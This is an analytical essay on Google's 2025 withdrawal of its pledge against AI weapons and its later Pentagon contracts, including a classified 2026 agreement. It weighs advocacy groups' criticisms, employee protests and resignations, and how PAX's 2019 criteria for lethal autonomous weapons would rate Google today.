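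The references to law and due diligence don't replace the pledge. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so a company could help build them and still maintain that it respected international law. Due diligence commits Google to examining a project's risks, but not to refusing any particular kind of project. Google also lists "user goals" among the things its oversight should serve, and if the user is an army, those goals may include killing people.

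### Google's reasons and its critics

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, defended the new principles in a post that day. They argued that since 2018 AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that countries were competing to lead in it. In their view, democracies should win that competition, and companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not explain why this required Google to drop the weapons pledge.

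There is a reasonable case for the change. The old pledge covered all weapons, including defensive ones, so Google could not have built software to guide an interceptor towards an incoming missile. Many people think that helping a democratic country defend itself is permissible or even admirable. Google's refusal might also have achieved little, because its competitors were willing to do the work. According to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all withdrawn similar restrictions in 2024.

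However, this is mostly an argument for a narrower pledge. Google could have allowed work on missile defence and still ruled out weapons that choose their own human targets. Stop Killer Robots suggested something like this in 2019, when its coordinator, Mary Wareham, wrote to the heads of Google and Alphabet recommending "a proactive public policy" against work on fully autonomous weapons. With a separate policy of that kind, Google could have dropped the general ban on weapons and kept the specific one.

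Human Rights Watch objected that Google did not explain how its products would "align with" human rights, and expected the change to contribute to a race to the bottom. It added that nobody outside Google knew how closely the company had followed the old principles, but that workers could at least cite them when they objected to a project. Stop Killer Robots was more worried about escalation, hacking and the loss of human control. Both organisations concluded that governments needed to regulate military AI by law.

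Human Rights Watch headlined its response "Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons", which went further than Google's announcement. Google had removed a prohibition and said it wanted to support national security, but it had not announced any weapons work.

### The contracts of 2025

Five months later, on 14 July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to help develop uses of AI for important national security missions. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, a ceiling Google acknowledged in its own announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025). The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to Anthropic at signing.

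*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her description is weak evidence of what Google itself built, because it covered four companies and the Pentagon had heavily redacted many of the documents.

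Still, this contract differs from most of Google's earlier military business because prototypes for the Pentagon are custom AI work. The AI Principles applied to such work even on the narrow reading Google's spokesperson gave in 2021. Under the old pledge, Google would have had to ask whether each warfighting prototype would "directly facilitate injury", but since February 2025 it has only had to weigh benefits against risks.

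In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to generative AI, initially for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. The old pledge might well have allowed this, because a general-purpose assistant that summarises documents is not a weapon. PAX and Privacy International expect the GenAI.mil contracts of Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and SpaceX to grow significantly.

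### The classified agreement of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified projects for "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributed the details to an anonymous source. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reported that several sources had confirmed the agreement, which amended the $200 million contract. Google did not deny the agreement. It said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" providing AI for national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

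The Pentagon has published little that would help anyone check the terms. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight AI companies for work on classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had provided "virtually no details" of the contracts. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on Google's classified work.

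MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes a reported clause under which Google's AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, or mass surveillance inside the United States unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

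The clause has one advantage over the 2018 pledge, which did not mention autonomous weapons or target selection. PAX had recommended in 2019 that companies address these weapons in their contracts, but it wanted the contracts to bar such uses. The clause says "should not", which is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for an obligation. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes the limits as advisory.

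The word "appropriate" is again the main difficulty. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Suppose the air force used Gemini to choose targets for a group of drones, and an officer had ten seconds to call off each attack. The Pentagon might consider that appropriate oversight even if Google did not. Under the reported terms, Google could complain but could not stop a lawful operation, and it might never hear of a classified one. If Gemini's filters blocked the request, the government could ask Google to change them.

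OpenAI seems to have kept more control than Google. It claims "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The reported wording largely supports Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, who complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

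A company can leave military decisions to the government and still decline to supply AI for a particular kind of weapon. The argument that companies should not have a veto over military operations therefore applies less well to their choice of what to sell. It is still a serious argument, because elected governments answer to voters and courts for how they fight, and Google's executives do not.

A company that insists on firmer terms could lose the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic after the company demanded that its models not be used for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons.

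### Protests and resignations

The day before the news broke, about 600 Google employees had urged Pichai to refuse classified work. The 2018 letter against Project Maven had far more signatures, and that time Google let the contract lapse. Employees were in a weaker position in 2026, as Human Rights Watch had anticipated, because they could no longer argue that Google was breaking its own published rule on weapons.

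Turner had spent months trying to prevent the agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, he describes drafting red lines and oversight rules for government contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. He says that Google never evaluated his draft and that senior managers had insisted the company would not give in to the Pentagon.

He also reports that after Google signed the agreement, Hassabis insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". That could be true since February 2025, because Google did not need to rewrite its principles again to sign. But they have clearly changed since 2018, and Hassabis co-wrote the post defending the February 2025 rewrite.

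Other staff left too. In June a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October the BBC spoke to several people who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, was among those who left that month. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced the classified deal, using sick leave and holiday. She objected to Google's contracts with both the United States and Israel, and feared that the company's technology would make it easier to "escalate the brutality of war".

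The resignations are good evidence that some of Google's researchers no longer trusted its assurances, but weaker evidence of how the Pentagon uses Gemini, since a researcher working on power grids would have no particular reason to know that.

### The drone contest Google left

Google has turned down at least one military project since it dropped the pledge. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg revealed the withdrawal on the day news of the classified agreement broke. *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review.

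This is probably the best evidence in Google's favour. Unlike the reviews Google described in 2018, this one concerned a military customer, and it apparently led the company to give up a chance at a large prize for work very close to what worried PAX. It suggests Google still treats building a weapon to order differently from supplying a general-purpose model. But Google withdrew quietly and did not announce a rule against such work, so it could enter the next contest without breaking any promise. And the Pentagon may be able to use Gemini for some of the same tasks under the classified agreement.

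### Applying the 2019 criteria

PAX's summary of its 2026 report gives no new grades. The grading below applies the 2019 criteria independently and is not a PAX rating.

PAX first asked whether a company was developing relevant technology. Google clearly is, as it was in 2019. Models that can interpret video, plan tasks and operate software could be useful in an autonomous weapon.

The second criterion is relevant military projects. Google has more of them than it had in 2019: the prototype contract, GenAI.mil, the classified agreement and its share of JWCC.

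The third criterion is whether the company has committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons. Google's current principles don't contain such a commitment, but there are three other candidates:

- **The clause in the classified agreement.** It addresses the right subject, but it is advisory, and the public knows of it only through leaks.
- **Google's stated red lines.** Axios reports that Google, like OpenAI, says it does not allow AI for autonomous weapons. This is closer to what PAX wanted, but hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives Google no veto.
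- **DeepMind's pledge of 2018.** DeepMind and Hassabis signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, signed a pledge against killer robots that year too, as Turner points out.

The DeepMind pledge is the strongest of these because it is public and specific, and has no exception for "appropriate" oversight. DeepMind also develops Gemini, the model the Pentagon is using. But PAX graded Google as a whole, and DeepMind's signature does not clearly bind its parent company, which signed the classified agreement anyway.

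PAX's stricter definition requires a company to ensure that its technology stays out of these weapons. Google can't do that if it has no say over lawful uses, and its commitments are far from clear. It would therefore be rated "high concern". A lenient grader might count the red lines or the contract clause as a commitment and spare Google the worst grade, but neither seems enough to justify the best one.

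The key to the table gives a different result, because there the grade depends on Google's reply:

| Google's reply to the survey | Grade under the key |
|---|---|
| None | High concern |
| It is not working on autonomous weapons | Medium concern |
| It explains a policy that PAX accepts as an answer | Best practice |

Medium concern seems the most likely of these, since IBM got that grade in 2019 for a similar answer about its current work. Google could try for a better rating by explaining its red lines and review process, and the key wouldn't require PAX to check them against the classified agreement. PAX would surely hesitate to rate Google best practice today, but it would have to use criteria outside its own key to refuse.

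### PAX's own view in 2026

PAX became much more critical of Google. Frank Slijper, the lead author of the 2019 survey, also worked on the June 2026 report with Privacy International. According to that report, what the 2018 pledge entailed "beyond window dressing" was debatable from the start.

PAX praised Google's safeguards in 2019, and later events gave it good reason to change its mind. But the pledge's loose wording was already public then, so when PAX awarded the grade, it could have raised a doubt that existed "from the start".

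In its 2026 report, PAX finds Microsoft's policies the best formulated among the technology giants, although it had rated the company as high concern in 2019. But in the summary PAX criticises Microsoft's conduct, citing its cooperation with the defence firms Anduril and Palantir and its extensive work with the Israeli armed forces.

PAX and Privacy International do not consider company policies a substitute for international rules, but they still ask companies to adopt clear public policies against contributing to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Such policies may do some good while states negotiate. PAX hoped that states would agree later in 2026 to start negotiating a treaty.

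They also want companies to stop supplying AI "for the use of force" until there are effective rules and safeguards. This demand goes well beyond the 2019 survey because it covers software that suggests targets to a human officer. Google could fall short even if it kept every autonomous weapon off its systems, since the reported terms of its classified agreement allow AI to help select targets with appropriate human oversight.
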